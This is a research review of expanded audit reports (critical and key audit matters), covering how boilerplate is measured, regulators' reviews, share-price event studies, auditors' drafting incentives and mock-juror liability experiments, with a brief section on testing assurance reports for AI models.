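| Phrase | Which companies it would fit |
|---|---|
| "the carrying value of goodwill was US$1,541 million" | EVRAZ only |
| Impairment charges of "US$540 million" | EVRAZ only |
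| "Decreases in steel prices" | Any steelmaker |
| "Increases in production costs" | Almost any manufacturer |
| "significant judgements about the future results of the business" | Any company with goodwill |
| "We tested the integrity of models with the assistance of our own specialists" | Any company with goodwill |
| "the assumptions used fell within an acceptable range" | Any company whose auditor was satisfied |

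The two dollar figures are the most specific items but probably the least useful, because EVRAZ had already published them in the accounts. The phrases about steel prices and production costs are more helpful. Management had warned that changes in discount rates, sales prices, sales volumes or cost control could each lead to more impairments, but EY told readers which assumptions mattered most, and only the auditor's judgment could add that information.

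The last phrase in the table is the most frustrating because EY knew what range it considered acceptable and where management's assumptions fell within it, but told readers only that they were inside the range. Investors made the same complaint to the FRC about the London Stock Exchange Group's report, where EY tested the effect of "reasonable alternative assumptions" without stating what they were.

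### How researchers measure boilerplate

Marking phrases by hand is slow, and people disagree about what counts as specific. Researchers who want to compare thousands of reports can use software instead. Three common measures give quite different results for these two invented sentences:

> A: We tested the discount rate for goodwill and found it toward the high end of our range.
>
> B: We tested the 9% discount rate for Brazilian goodwill and found it toward the low end of our range.

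The discount rate converts future cash into today's value. A lower rate makes a business look more valuable, so management is being cautious in A and less cautious in B.

Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears:

> cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in A and B. The result ranges from 0, when the texts have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. A has 14 words and B has 16, and they share 13. Neither sentence repeats a word, so the similarity is 13 ÷ (√14 × √16), or 0.87.

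Another method is to count shared four-word phrases. B contains 13 four-word phrases, counting one from each possible starting word, and only "goodwill and found it" also appears in A, so the share is 1 ÷ 13, or about 8%. In a real study, researchers would first find the phrases that recur across many companies' reports and then calculate how much of each report consists of them.

Researchers can also count specific details, such as names, dates and figures, and divide by the number of words. A has none, while B has two, "9%" and "Brazilian", which is 12.5 per 100 words.

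| Measure | Result for A and B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.87, so very similar | Word order, and whether different words mean the same thing |
| Shared four-word phrases | 8% of B, so very different | Copying disguised by small edits |
| Specific details per 100 words | 0 for A, 12.5 for B | Whether the details are new or important |

Adding two details to sentence A and changing one word breaks up 10 of its 11 four-word phrases but lowers the cosine only to 0.87. "The auditor challenged management" and "management challenged the auditor" have a cosine of 1 but no four-word phrase in common. To reduce some of these problems, researchers often give less weight to common words such as "the", which make any two English texts look alike. They also need to remove the PCAOB's fixed introduction before comparing texts.

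Changing only "high" to "low" in sentence A reverses the auditor's finding about management's caution. Yet the cosine between the two versions is 0.93, 64% of the four-word phrases still match, and neither version has any specific details, so all three measures would suggest boilerplate. EVRAZ's goodwill figure would raise its report's score for specific details, even though the figure was already published.

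Specific wording can still be a sign of better audit work. Slavin and Fang (2024), in *A Pilot Empirical Study of “Intra-Firm Boilerplate” CAM Reporting*, cite Zeng and colleagues (2021), who found that KAMs with company-specific language were associated with higher audit quality and less earnings manipulation at Chinese companies. This correlation may simply reflect that careful auditors also write more carefully.

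### More detail in Britain, but few findings

The FRC reviewed 153 reports from the first year of the British rule and 278 from the second, the latter covering nearly 80% of the largest companies on London's main market. After the first review, the FRC (2015) announced that many auditors had made "quite radical changes" that went beyond the requirements. The second review found further progress:

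| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 153 | 278 |
| Risk descriptions that the FRC judged specific | 61% | 87% |
| Reports that included findings | 3 (2%) | 56 (20%) |

The FRC was judging the results of its own rule and acknowledged that its classification of wording was subjective, but another change supports its conclusion. In the first year, many auditors listed the risks that managers might override controls or commit fraud in recording revenue, which auditing standards require them to consider in every audit. Far fewer did so in the second year. This was an improvement, because describing a risk that applies to every company is boilerplate.

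The topics were still fairly predictable. In the second year, 43% of reports covered goodwill impairment, 43% covered tax and 42% covered revenue. Managers have to make large estimates in these areas, so similar topics don't prove that auditors copied each other.

Findings were much rarer than risks. The three reports with findings in the first year all came from one partner at KPMG. In the report on Rolls-Royce's 2014 accounts, KPMG called the profit estimates in civil aerospace "mildly cautious", as it had the year before. An estimate could also be graded balanced or mildly optimistic. All of these grades are compatible with an unqualified opinion, so readers can't learn the grade from the opinion alone. If an auditor's grade moved from cautious to optimistic, readers would have some warning before the accounts were wrong enough for the auditor to object.

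Deloitte went further in its report on Intermediate Capital Group, an investment firm. It disclosed that its tests of some collateralised loan obligations, which are investments backed by pools of company loans, gave values that differed from management's by more than Deloitte's 5% tolerance. Management then reduced the balance by £504,000. Readers can therefore see how strict the test was and how large an error the company corrected. The FRC described this disclosure as highly unusual.

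Most of the rise from 3 reports with findings to 56 came from PwC, which had adopted the practice as a policy. PwC wrote 44 of the 56, which was more than half of its reports in the sample. The other firms included findings in only 12 of their 199 reports. KPMG had offered its version to all its clients, but few accepted. The firms told the FRC that companies showed little interest in the practice.

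Auditors also objected in principle to reporting a finding on each risk. They plan an audit to support an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and separate findings might look like a series of "mini-opinions". PwC therefore put its findings inside the description of its work instead of under a separate heading, which the FRC noted sometimes made them hard to find among the more generic statements. The objection is a good reason to word findings carefully, but KPMG and Deloitte had shown that auditors could report them and still give a single opinion.

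Many of the investors who spoke to the FRC were disappointed that auditors so rarely explained changes from one year to the next. In a smaller sample of 110 reports, only 24 explained why the areas of focus differed from the previous year's. Explanations of why nothing had changed were even rarer. Deloitte gave one for the broadcaster Sky, saying the risks were the same because neither the business nor the materiality assessment had changed significantly. Without such an explanation, a reader who sees the same text two years in a row can't tell whether the auditor reconsidered the risk or just copied the paragraph.

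### Repeated wording among the Dow 30

Slavin and Fang looked for this kind of repetition in the United States. They examined the CAMs in the fiscal 2019 and 2020 annual filings of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Each author coded the CAMs separately, then they compared results. They found that 37% of the 2020 CAMs were virtually the same as in 2019. The rest covered new topics or had changed significantly.

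The 37% is more striking because the pandemic changed the outlook for most businesses in 2020. Slavin and Fang argue that even when a topic stays the same, the facts around it usually change. In a calmer year, the proportion might well have been higher.

Still, the study is small and covers only the first two years of CAMs at some of America's biggest companies. An unchanged CAM may also be accurate, if the same estimate is equally hard to audit each year. And the other 63% weren't necessarily original, because the study compared each company's CAMs with its own from the year before. A new CAM that an auditor had adapted from another company's report would not have counted as boilerplate. The study left comparisons between audit firms for later research.

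### What auditors told researchers about their own CAMs

In *Old Institutions, New Report*, Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms (University of Wisconsin–Madison and University of Houston) examined how auditors produce this text. They used interviews and questionnaires with 30 partners, directors and senior managers, all of whom had been closely involved in introducing CAMs at one of seven large firms.

The auditors drafted CAMs from their firm's templates and writing guides, and the firm's national office then reviewed the drafts several times. They also followed five informal rules:

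- Don't be an outlier: keep the number, topics and wording of CAMs close to those of similar companies.
- Never report zero CAMs.
- Include at least one CAM that will recur.
- Don't surprise the client.
- Don't surprise the people who read the report.

The third rule may explain some of the repetition among the Dow 30. If auditors choose a matter partly because it will recur next year, they can also reuse last year's paragraph. The rule against reporting none removes a possibly useful signal, since readers can't easily tell a straightforward audit from a very difficult one if both have a CAM. The participants recognised this and doubted that CAMs made the audit report more useful. Even very experienced auditors struggled to explain what a good CAM would contain.

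These are the recollections of 30 people about the first years of a new rule, so they can't establish how common each practice was. But the participants had little reason to understate the value of work that took their firms so much effort.

Under the rule against surprising readers, auditors discussed their CAMs with management early, which gave the company time to expand its own disclosures before the report came out. The new information then appeared in the notes to the accounts, so the CAM itself contained nothing new. Griffith and colleagues cite two studies of company filings that fit this account, by Burke and colleagues (2022) and Drake and colleagues (2022). A researcher who compared the accounts with the CAM would find the CAM redundant, even if the company had added the matching sentence only because the CAM was coming.

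## How investors react to expanded audit reports

If a CAM gave investors important news about a company, they would buy or sell its shares after reading it. Researchers have therefore looked for unusual price moves and trading around the days companies publish their audit reports. On average they have found very little, across several countries and versions of the rule. That doesn't settle whether the reports are useful, because investors can miss real information and some useful documents never affect share prices.

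### How an event study works

An event study is a test of whether prices or trading volume move unusually when a document comes out. Researchers choose a short window around the release, often three days, and subtract the market's return from the return on the company's shares:

> abnormal return = return on the share − return on the market

If a share loses 3% over the three days while the market loses 2%, its abnormal return is −1%. Subtracting the market's return removes the effect of news that applies to every company, such as a change in interest rates.

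Next, the researchers average the results for many companies and decide whether to keep the minus signs. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million after a clean audit report and $60 million after an adverse one, and investors put the chance of an adverse report at 2%. Before the report comes out, the company should be worth $99.2 million (0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 60). A clean report then raises the price by 0.8%, and an adverse report cuts it by 39.5%. Over many such companies the gains and losses cancel, so the average abnormal return is zero even though every report moved a price. Researchers who want to know whether reports matter therefore often ignore the signs and average the size of the moves, which here is about 1.6%. They keep the signs when they want to know whether a particular disclosure is bad news.

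Abnormal volume is trading above the company's usual level. According to the International Federation of Accountants article *Research Insights—Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, abnormal returns reflect the average change in investors' beliefs, while abnormal volume reflects changes in individual investors' beliefs. If one shareholder finds a report alarming and sells to another who finds it reassuring, volume rises but the price may not change.

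Companies publish the audit report inside the annual report, together with the accounts and the managers' discussion of the year, so a price move could be a reaction to any of these. According to *The art of conversation*, the release of the annual report also barely affects the share prices of many actively traded companies, partly because they have already announced their earnings.

### Why researchers need a control group

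One way to isolate the audit report is to compare investors' reactions before and after the rules changed. But other things change over the same period. A difference-in-differences comparison deals with this by using a control group of companies that the new rule didn't cover:

> effect = (after − before, companies with CAMs) − (after − before, companies without CAMs)

The first year of CAMs shows how a study without a control group can mislead. In June 2020, Minutti-Meza (2020) and four other accounting academics sent the PCAOB an early analysis of 18,286 annual reports filed since January 2016. They measured how far share prices moved, in either direction, in the two days after each filing. Auditors of companies with at least $700 million of publicly traded shares already had to report CAMs, and smaller companies formed the control group.

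| Change in the average size of the price move, in percentage points | Companies with CAMs | Companies without CAMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filings to mid-April 2020 | +1.1 | +3.5 | −2.4 |
| Without filings after mid-February 2020 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

Over the whole period, investors' reactions grew at companies with CAMs, but they grew 2.4 points more at companies without them, because share prices fell sharply when the pandemic began and smaller companies probably suffered more. Nobody took this difference to mean that CAMs calmed investors. Without the filings from the pandemic period, the difference shrank to 0.2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Longer or more numerous CAMs made no noticeable difference either.

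A control group is only useful if both groups would have changed by about the same amount without the new rule. The pandemic made that assumption false, and no formula can correct for this.

### No detectable reaction in Britain

Britain's 2013 rule on expanded audit reports applied to companies with a premium listing on London's main market, while companies on the junior Alternative Investment Market (AIM) kept the old report until 2017. In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups from two years before the change to two years after, with the AIM companies as the control group.

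The average audit report grew from 757 words to 2,400 and described four risks of misstatement, according to IFAC's article, in which the researchers summarised an earlier version of the study. The researchers left out banks, insurers and other financial companies. They measured abnormal returns and trading volume over the three days around the release of each annual report.

Gutierrez and colleagues found no evidence that investors reacted more to the new reports than to the old ones. They also found no stronger reaction to reports that were longer, listed more risks, used a different materiality threshold or described risks that the company's audit committee hadn't mentioned.

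The comparison is imperfect because AIM companies are smaller and more lightly regulated than main-market companies. A new governance code also took effect at about the same time and required main-market companies' audit committees to describe significant accounting issues themselves. Investors therefore got two new documents about much the same risks, which makes it hard to tell what effect either would have had alone.

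In a doctoral thesis, *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?*, Reid (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion about the two documents together, finding that they reduced information asymmetry, the gap between what better-informed and worse-informed investors know. Reid also found some evidence that the reduction was larger at companies whose auditors tended to write more detailed reports. If that is right, specific wording helped some investors catch up with others, which needn't move the price much.

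### Three explanations for the missing reaction

In *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022) tested three possible reasons why investors did not react immediately to expanded audit reports in Britain.

Audit reports are long and technical, and a three-day window would miss the reaction of anyone who read one a month later. Returns over much longer periods, however, showed no evidence of a delayed reaction.

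The researchers also tested whether the risks had any bearing on a company's value. They examined whether share prices related differently to earnings and to book value (a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in the accounts) when the audit report listed many risks than when it listed few. The results indicated that auditors had picked relevant matters, because the risks captured uncertainty in the accounts. Companies with more reported risks also went on to generate less cash from their operations, though not lower profits relative to their assets.

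The remaining explanation was that investors already knew about the risks. The researchers searched by hand through earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference call transcripts, and found that companies had already disclosed the vast majority of the risks, mostly in the annual reports or earnings announcements.

The timing of the British rule makes this result more convincing. The regulator announced the rule less than four months before it took effect, so companies had little time to add disclosures in anticipation of the risks auditors would mention. The audit reports differed from one another, but they repeated information that was already available.

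A few of the risks were new, and Lennox and colleagues found no reaction to those either. They calculated that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an average price fall of 0.3% per new risk. That is a small fall, so the test was fairly sensitive, but it could detect only an average effect. If one new risk in 50 cut the share price by 5% and the other 49 had no effect, the average fall would be 0.1%, which the test would probably miss.

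One of their additional checks seems to be weaker evidence than the search by hand. They tested whether share prices changed over the year in response to unexpected risks and unexpected earnings, found no significant effect of either, and concluded that the market already knew about the risks. But earnings surprises normally do affect share prices, so a test that missed that effect could easily have missed the effect of the risks too.

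### What American investors did with CAMs

Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters*, also used a difference-in-differences design and found that CAMs, on average, gave the market no new information. Similarly, the regulator's own economists, in the PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022), found no systematic evidence that investors responded to CAMs at smaller companies in the first year, just as they had found none for large companies in 2020. The PCAOB staff suggested that investors may still have been learning how to use CAMs, which is possible, though a regulator has reason to hope this is true of its own rule.

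Burke and colleagues then separated predictable CAMs from surprising ones, using statistical models to predict how many CAMs a company would have and on which subjects. If a company has spent billions on acquisitions, for example, people who follow it would expect a CAM about goodwill but might be surprised by one about inventory. The researchers found "limited initial evidence" that share prices fell when auditors disclosed unexpected CAMs. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* omits that qualification and presents the reaction as an established exception. The finding makes sense, because only a surprise should change a reader's estimate, but it still needs to be confirmed with data from later years.

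The clearest change Burke and colleagues found was in the financial statement footnotes that CAMs refer to, which management revised significantly. *Are Critical Audit Matters Informative?*, by Klevak, Livnat and colleagues, reports that an earlier version of Burke and colleagues' study found these footnotes became longer and used more language about uncertainty. This fits what auditors told Griffith and colleagues about warning their clients early.

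Surveys suggest that most of the changes to companies' disclosures were modest. Of 920 audit partners who answered a PCAOB survey in 2021, about a quarter said a client had changed its disclosures because of CAMs, usually by adding detail or adjusting a few words to match the auditor's. PCAOB staff also interviewed nine finance executives who prepare company accounts, and none reported a significant change.

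Price moves give little support to the idea that CAMs informed investors through the footnotes. The footnotes and the CAMs come out in the same filing, so a study of price moves around the filing date should pick up reactions to both. The average reaction was close to nothing, so the extra detail in the footnotes can't have surprised investors much either, unless companies had already released it in an earlier document. The new footnotes may still help someone who needs to understand the accounts but isn't trading on them that week.

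Huang's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Do Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Impact Investor Behavior?* (2021), also found no significant price reaction on average. But prices fell after CAMs at companies with high short interest, where many investors had already bet that the share price would fall. Huang interpreted this as investors using CAMs to confirm opinions they already held. For example, an investor who suspects that a company has inflated its revenue may well take a CAM on revenue as support, even though the auditor has accepted the figures.

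Huang also measured the earnings response coefficient, which is how strongly a company's share price responds when it announces earnings that differ from expectations. For example, if earnings 10% above expectations used to raise the share price by 2% and now raise it by 3%, investors may trust the company's figures more. Huang found a stronger response at companies with CAMs, especially those with more CAMs, and the effect came from clients of the largest audit firms. Investors seemed to see the accounts as more reliable under the new rule, although they did not react to the CAMs themselves. *The art of conversation* advises great caution with such tests, because nobody knows when share prices would absorb the content of an audit report or whether CAMs cause the stronger response.

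### Longer CAMs, lower returns

The main American evidence of a reaction comes from Klevak and colleagues, who compared companies with extensive CAMs to companies with brief ones, not to companies without CAMs.

Their working paper covers 2,029 annual reports that large companies filed between July 2019 and May 2020. The wording of CAMs was fairly uniform, with an average cosine similarity of 43% between two companies' texts and up to 87% among clients of the same audit firm. The researchers therefore used software to count topics and audit procedures as well as words. They had six measures of how extensive a company's CAMs were.

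Over the three days around the filing, companies with the most extensive critical audit matters (CAMs) had returns 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points lower than those with the least extensive, depending on the measure. The researchers adjusted for company size, earnings surprises and the tone of the latest conference call. Share prices at companies with extensive CAMs were also more volatile in the ten days after filing than in the ten days before. Analysts lowered their earnings forecasts more for these companies and disagreed more with one another. On the next quarterly conference calls of 439 companies, almost a quarter of the sample, managers and analysts discussed a topic that a CAM had raised.

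These results could be consistent with the others. Suppose investors had expected CAMs of medium length, so long CAMs lowered the share price by 0.8% and short ones raised it by 0.8%. The average across all companies would be zero, as Burke and colleagues and Huang found. Minutti-Meza's letter would also show almost no effect, since it measured the size of price moves and not their direction.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the length of the CAMs caused the difference. Companies with long CAMs tend to be larger, and analysts disagreed more about them before the filing. Auditors write more about complicated companies, whose shares may fall for reasons unrelated to the audit report. Adjusting for a few characteristics removes only part of this problem.

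The pandemic is an even bigger problem, because 71% of the companies filed in February 2020. Klevak and colleagues got similar results when they excluded filings made after 1 March, but that doesn't exclude enough. According to the dates in Minutti-Meza's letter, the market disruption began around the middle of February, and the ten days after a filing in the last week of that month run into March. If companies with hard-to-value assets also had more to lose from the pandemic, their shares would have become more volatile whatever their auditors wrote.

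Such a reaction could mean that CAMs inform investors or that they mislead them. The working paper presents it as evidence that CAMs are informative. The published article, *Critical Audit Matters: Possible Market Misinterpretation* (Klevak, Livnat and colleagues, 2022), instead examines whether investors "erroneously" see companies with longer CAMs as riskier. A later summary, *Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024), also treats the lower returns and higher volatility as side effects of a rule meant to provide clarity. The auditor was satisfied with the accounts in the end, so investors who take a long CAM as a warning may be making a mistake.

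A price reaction doesn't prove that a report is informative, because readers may have changed their estimates in the wrong direction. If investors had misread long CAMs, share prices should have recovered as the mistake became clear, but Klevak and colleagues found no such drift in returns after the initial reaction. This counts slightly against a misreading, although the market in spring 2020 was so turbulent that a 1.5% recovery would be hard to see. Researchers could also test for a misreading by checking whether companies with long CAMs later had more misstatements or worse results than investors had expected.

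### Markets where investors know less

If British investors ignored the new reports because they already knew about the risks, audit reports should matter more where companies disclose less. China seems a good place to test this. Goh, Li and Wang (2019), in *Informativeness of the Expanded Audit Report*, note that many listed companies there are state-controlled and have little incentive to disclose bad news quickly.

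China required KAMs from January 2017 for companies listed in both mainland China and Hong Kong, and from January 2018 for those listed only on the mainland. Goh and colleagues could therefore use each group as a control for the other.

Research on expanded audit reports found little or no change in the size of price moves around the release of annual reports. But trading volume rose, which suggests that the audit reports changed some investors' minds, though not all in the same direction. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings and moved less in step with the rest of the market. These effects were larger at small companies, companies that few analysts followed and companies not owned by the state. Downloads of audit reports also increased relative to downloads of annual reports.

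Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor’s Report*, came to the opposite conclusion, that KAMs provide little company-specific or value-relevant information. They compared companies listed in Hong Kong with companies on the mainland, so their samples were large but came from two rather different markets. Goh and colleagues stayed within the mainland market, but one of their two groups contained only about 90 companies. Given these weaknesses, it isn't clear which result deserves more trust.

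AIM, Britain's junior market, offers another test because investors there also have relatively poor information. Its companies adopted expanded reports in 2017. In *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, Gutierrez and colleagues found only a marginal increase in trading volume, and the result depended heavily on how they measured it. *The art of conversation* cites a study by Bédard and colleagues (2019) of France, where auditors have had to justify their main assessments since 2003. The study found no reaction to the first disclosures or to new ones in later years.

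The Chinese result therefore supports the idea that readers with fewer other sources learn more, but the British result supports it only weakly. Minutti-Meza worked on the studies of the British main market, AIM and Hong Kong, and on the early American analysis, so the four findings are not fully independent. The PCAOB's staff and Huang did reach similar average results separately.

### Going-concern opinions

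A going-concern opinion is a much stronger message than a CAM or KAM, because the auditor warns of serious doubt that the company can stay in business. It should therefore be the audit report most likely to move share prices.

Prices fall around such warnings. *The art of conversation* cites a study by Menon and Williams (2010) that found a negative reaction in the United States. But companies often announce bad earnings at about the same time. After accounting for those announcements, Myers and colleagues (2018) found that most of the fall was a reaction to the earnings and that the auditor's warning added little. In Australia, Ogneva and Subramanyam (2007) found no reaction. The best current estimate is therefore that the warning itself causes only a small part of the fall.

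Yet going-concern opinions do contain information. Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), also cited in *The art of conversation*, found that adding these opinions to several statistical models improved their predictions of which companies would default. Auditors seem to combine many signs of trouble, including some that the usual financial ratios don't capture.

An audit opinion can predict default and still have little effect on the share price if shareholders have already watched the company lose money for a year. In older research that Klevak and colleagues review, investors reacted to qualified and modified opinions mainly when they were unexpected. Even a rare adverse report is news to investors only if it differs from what they already believe.

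### What a price test can miss

A lack of reaction might also mean that investors overlooked something. UT Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes research by Czerney, Schmidt and Thompson on more than 30,000 clean audit reports from 2000 to 2009. Companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later if the auditor had added explanatory language to the standard text. In a follow-up study, however, the researchers found hardly any price reaction when these reports came out. They thought this was partly because investors already had the information and partly because they failed to react to what the auditor told them. A price test alone can't separate these explanations, so a report may be informative even if nobody acts on it.

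In experiments, people do respond to the text when researchers put it in front of them, which supports the idea that attention is part of the problem. *The art of conversation* describes several such studies. Christensen and colleagues (2014) showed nonprofessional investors a CAM about an asset that was hard to value. These investors were more likely to change their investment decision than people who saw a standard audit report or who read the same information elsewhere in the annual report. The information was apparently more credible coming from the auditor. The effect was weaker if the auditor then explained clearly how the matter had been resolved. Sirois and colleagues (2018) tracked readers' eyes and found that a KAM led them to look at the company's related disclosures sooner and more closely.

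In an experiment described in UT Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), participants became less confident in the area the auditor had called critical, but no less confident in the financial statements as a whole. That is roughly the right way to read a critical audit matter. Such a narrow change in opinion would also produce little or no price reaction, since the share price depends on the whole company.

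Outside the laboratory, many investors never see the text. In the PCAOB's 2020 survey, only 31% of the investors who responded had seen a CAM. By 2022 the figure was 57%, and 80% of those who had read CAMs said they used them to identify risks. Only 53 investors completed the 2022 survey, so its figures are rough. Investors who suggested improvements wanted less generic language, and some wanted to know the outcome of the auditor's tests. These requests suggest that they saw some value in CAMs.

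Lenders may have more use for an audit report than shareholders do. A bank gains nothing if the borrower does unusually well but can lose its money if the accounts are wrong, so it has good reason to study the risks of misstatement. Porumb and colleagues (2019), also cited in *The art of conversation*, found that British companies got less stringent loan terms after the switch to expanded reports. They also found some evidence that companies with fewer risks in the audit report got better terms. A study of share prices over three days would not detect these differences in loan terms.

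An audit can also be valuable before anyone reads the report. Managers may choose a more realistic estimate because they expect a careful auditor, or correct an error that the auditor finds. In the invented example, an event study measures the rise from $99.2 million to $100 million when the clean report comes out. It doesn't show what investors would have paid for the company if it had no auditor, which might be $80 million. In that case, most of the audit's value would already be in the price before the report came out.

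*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* examines the introduction of public oversight of auditors in the United States, which reached companies at different times. After oversight began, investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news, and trading around annual reports increased. The standard wording of the audit report stayed the same, but investors had more reason to believe the figures it accompanied.

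However, this argument could defend any report that nobody reacts to. A claim that a report disciplines managers needs evidence that managers or auditors behave differently because of it, and for expanded reports that evidence is thin. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) found that British accounts improved after 2013, but when Gutierrez and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, some disappeared and others depended on the years and formulas they chose. In the United States, only 3% of the partners who audited large companies, and fewer than 1% of those who audited smaller ones, told the PCAOB that they had changed their audit procedures because of CAMs. Most of the discipline probably comes from the audit itself and the threat of an adverse opinion, both of which existed long before expanded reports.

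An audit report can also help investors by confirming what they already believe. An investor who thinks a company is probably sound may feel surer after reading that the auditor tested the most doubtful estimate and accepted it. The investor's best guess about the company's value hardly changes, so the price hardly changes either, but a surer investor might lend for longer or spend less time checking. This benefit depends on investors believing that the auditor would have reported a problem.

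### Applying the tests to assurance on AI

All of these studies concern financial audits, and share prices would be a poor test of whether assurance reports on AI inform their readers. A share price reflects what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If an assessor reported that a model made a biological attack more likely, most of the expected harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. The price would fall only to the extent that investors expected lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. At a company with many other businesses, even a serious finding about one model might have too small an effect to distinguish from ordinary price movements. A privately held developer has no daily share price to study.

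Experiments like those on CAMs would suit the purpose better. Researchers could give people the same background on a model, ask them to estimate the probability of a particular failure, then show a random half an assurance report and ask everyone again. They could also test whether readers give a fact more weight when the assessor states it than when the developer does, as Christensen and colleagues did with auditors and management. To avoid the difficulty with Klevak and colleagues' results, the researchers would need to check whether the report moved estimates closer to what the assessor's full evidence supports, not just whether it moved them.

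## Why auditors' wording becomes standard

Expanded audit reports may move share prices so little partly because auditors have little to gain from writing more revealing ones. Readers may treat a long, frank description as bad news, and a jury may treat it as an admission. Familiar wording gets through a firm's internal review more easily, and the client, who pays for the audit, sees the draft before outsiders do. When the American rule on critical audit matters (CAMs) was still a proposal, auditors worried about lawsuits. Once they had to write CAMs, the auditors interviewed by researchers talked far more about not standing out.

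### Readers who take a long report as a warning

Klevak and colleagues found that companies with longer CAMs had lower returns around the filing date. Managers who noticed this would want shorter CAMs the next year, and their auditors would have no strong reason to refuse. Kate Suslava of Bucknell University, who worked on that study, examined whether CAMs did get shorter with Mary Durkin and Kristyn Calabrese of the University of San Diego.

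The analysis covered 5,391 annual reports with critical audit matters (CAMs), filed between June 2019 and May 2021. According to CFO Dive, auditors disclosed fewer CAMs in the second year and gave less information about their audit procedures. CAMs on tax positions fell by 6%, on intangible assets by 3% and on leases by 2%. Details of analytical procedures, in which auditors compare a company's figures with the patterns they would expect, fell by 12%.

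The decline continued, from an average of 1.69 CAMs per report at large companies in fiscal 2020 to 1.43 in 2022, according to PCAOB figures in Intelligize's *No CAM Do*. By then, nearly two-thirds of reports had a single CAM, up from 49%. A reader penalty could produce this pattern. If most companies have two CAMs, an auditor with three has a reason to drop one, and once enough auditors have done so, two starts to look like a lot. The process would stop at one, because auditors avoid reporting none.

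But nobody has shown that readers caused the decline. The researchers wrote only that the share-price reaction "could have alerted managers and auditors". To notice it, managers would have had to spot a difference of less than two percentage points during the pandemic's market turmoil. *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (2026) points out that attention to CAMs has waned since their introduction. A reader penalty is therefore a poor explanation for the later years, because readers who have stopped paying attention can't punish anyone.

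The rival explanation is that auditors got better at the job. *Changes in the Reporting of Critical Audit Matters* (Calabrese, Durkin and Suslava, 2026) extended the comparison to four years and gave this explanation much more weight. CAMs became fewer and shorter, even after the researchers adjusted for client and auditor characteristics. They still varied with a client's size, complexity, profitability, liquidity and uncertainty. Audits with more CAMs cost more in the first year, but in later years they cost less. The researchers concluded that CAMs had stayed informative while auditors had become more efficient. Auditors of large companies also told the PCAOB that they generally spent no more time on CAMs in the second year than in the first.

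In that second year, though, auditors were dropping subjects rather than writing more concisely. In an earlier version of the study, which covered large companies, Calabrese and colleagues found fewer CAMs and fewer audit procedures, but CAM sections of the same average length, so auditors were writing more about the subjects they kept. Some subjects would have disappeared anyway. One partner told Griffith and colleagues about a client that had written off much of its goodwill, which removed the main reason for the previous year's CAM. American companies also had to adopt a new lease accounting standard in 2019, a one-time task. CAMs did get shorter over four years, so auditors may have learned to write more concisely later.

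The lasting link between CAMs and complexity doesn't rule out a reader penalty either, because complicated companies would still have the most CAMs if every auditor dropped the least important one. A better test would be whether auditors cut more CAMs at companies whose shares had fallen after the first ones. The earlier version of the study is a partial test, since it links the cuts to previous uncertainty among investors. But it also links them to changes in a company's complexity and performance, which would change the audit itself.

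### Whether a warning helps the auditor in court

If a company's accounts turn out to be wrong, investors may sue the auditor for negligence. A CAM about the faulty item could then help either side, because it shows that the auditor warned readers but also that the auditor knew the item was risky and still missed the error. Researchers have tested which matters more by giving mock jurors a case in which an auditor missed a misstatement. Only some versions of the audit report included a CAM.

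Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016), in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision*, found that critical audit matter (CAM) paragraphs made auditors more likely to be held liable. Jurors tend to excuse an auditor whose client followed a precise accounting rule, because the rule left the auditor little choice. A CAM weakens that excuse by making the auditor seem to have had more control over the outcome. In this experiment with 234 students, even a CAM on an unrelated subject increased liability under a precise rule. A CAM increased liability less under a vaguer rule, where the excuse was already weaker.

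Brasel and colleagues (2016) got nearly the opposite result from 528 online participants. Gold and Heilmann (2019) report in *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)* that CAMs reduced liability in that experiment, but only if the misstatement would otherwise have been hard to foresee. A plausible reason is that a warning helps the auditor only when it alerts readers to something they wouldn't have known to worry about.

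Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of question the auditor had to answer. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, first tested MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys. These participants held the auditor less responsible for a misstatement discovered in an area that a critical audit matter had covered. In an early summary of the research, UT Austin called this effect an implied disclaimer.

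In a second experiment, students acting as mock jurors held the auditor less responsible when a CAM concerned an uncertain measurement, such as the value of an asset that rarely trades. This protection did not come from CAMs about categorical decisions, such as whether a contract counts as a lease. Jurors can probably accept that an estimate was bound to be rough and that the auditor warned them. When a question has a right answer, the same warning suggests that the auditor saw the problem and still got it wrong. The precise rules in Gimbar and colleagues' study resemble this second situation, which would explain why CAMs hurt the auditor there.

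Two more experiments make the evidence less clear. Brown and colleagues (2016), also in Gold and Heilmann's review, found no significant overall effect among 239 online participants and 116 law students. *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities* reports that a related CAM made jurors judge auditors more negligent unless the audit report explained what "reasonable assurance" means. The international standard requires this explanation, but the PCAOB left the requirement out of its final rule, so American auditors may be at slightly greater risk of being judged negligent.

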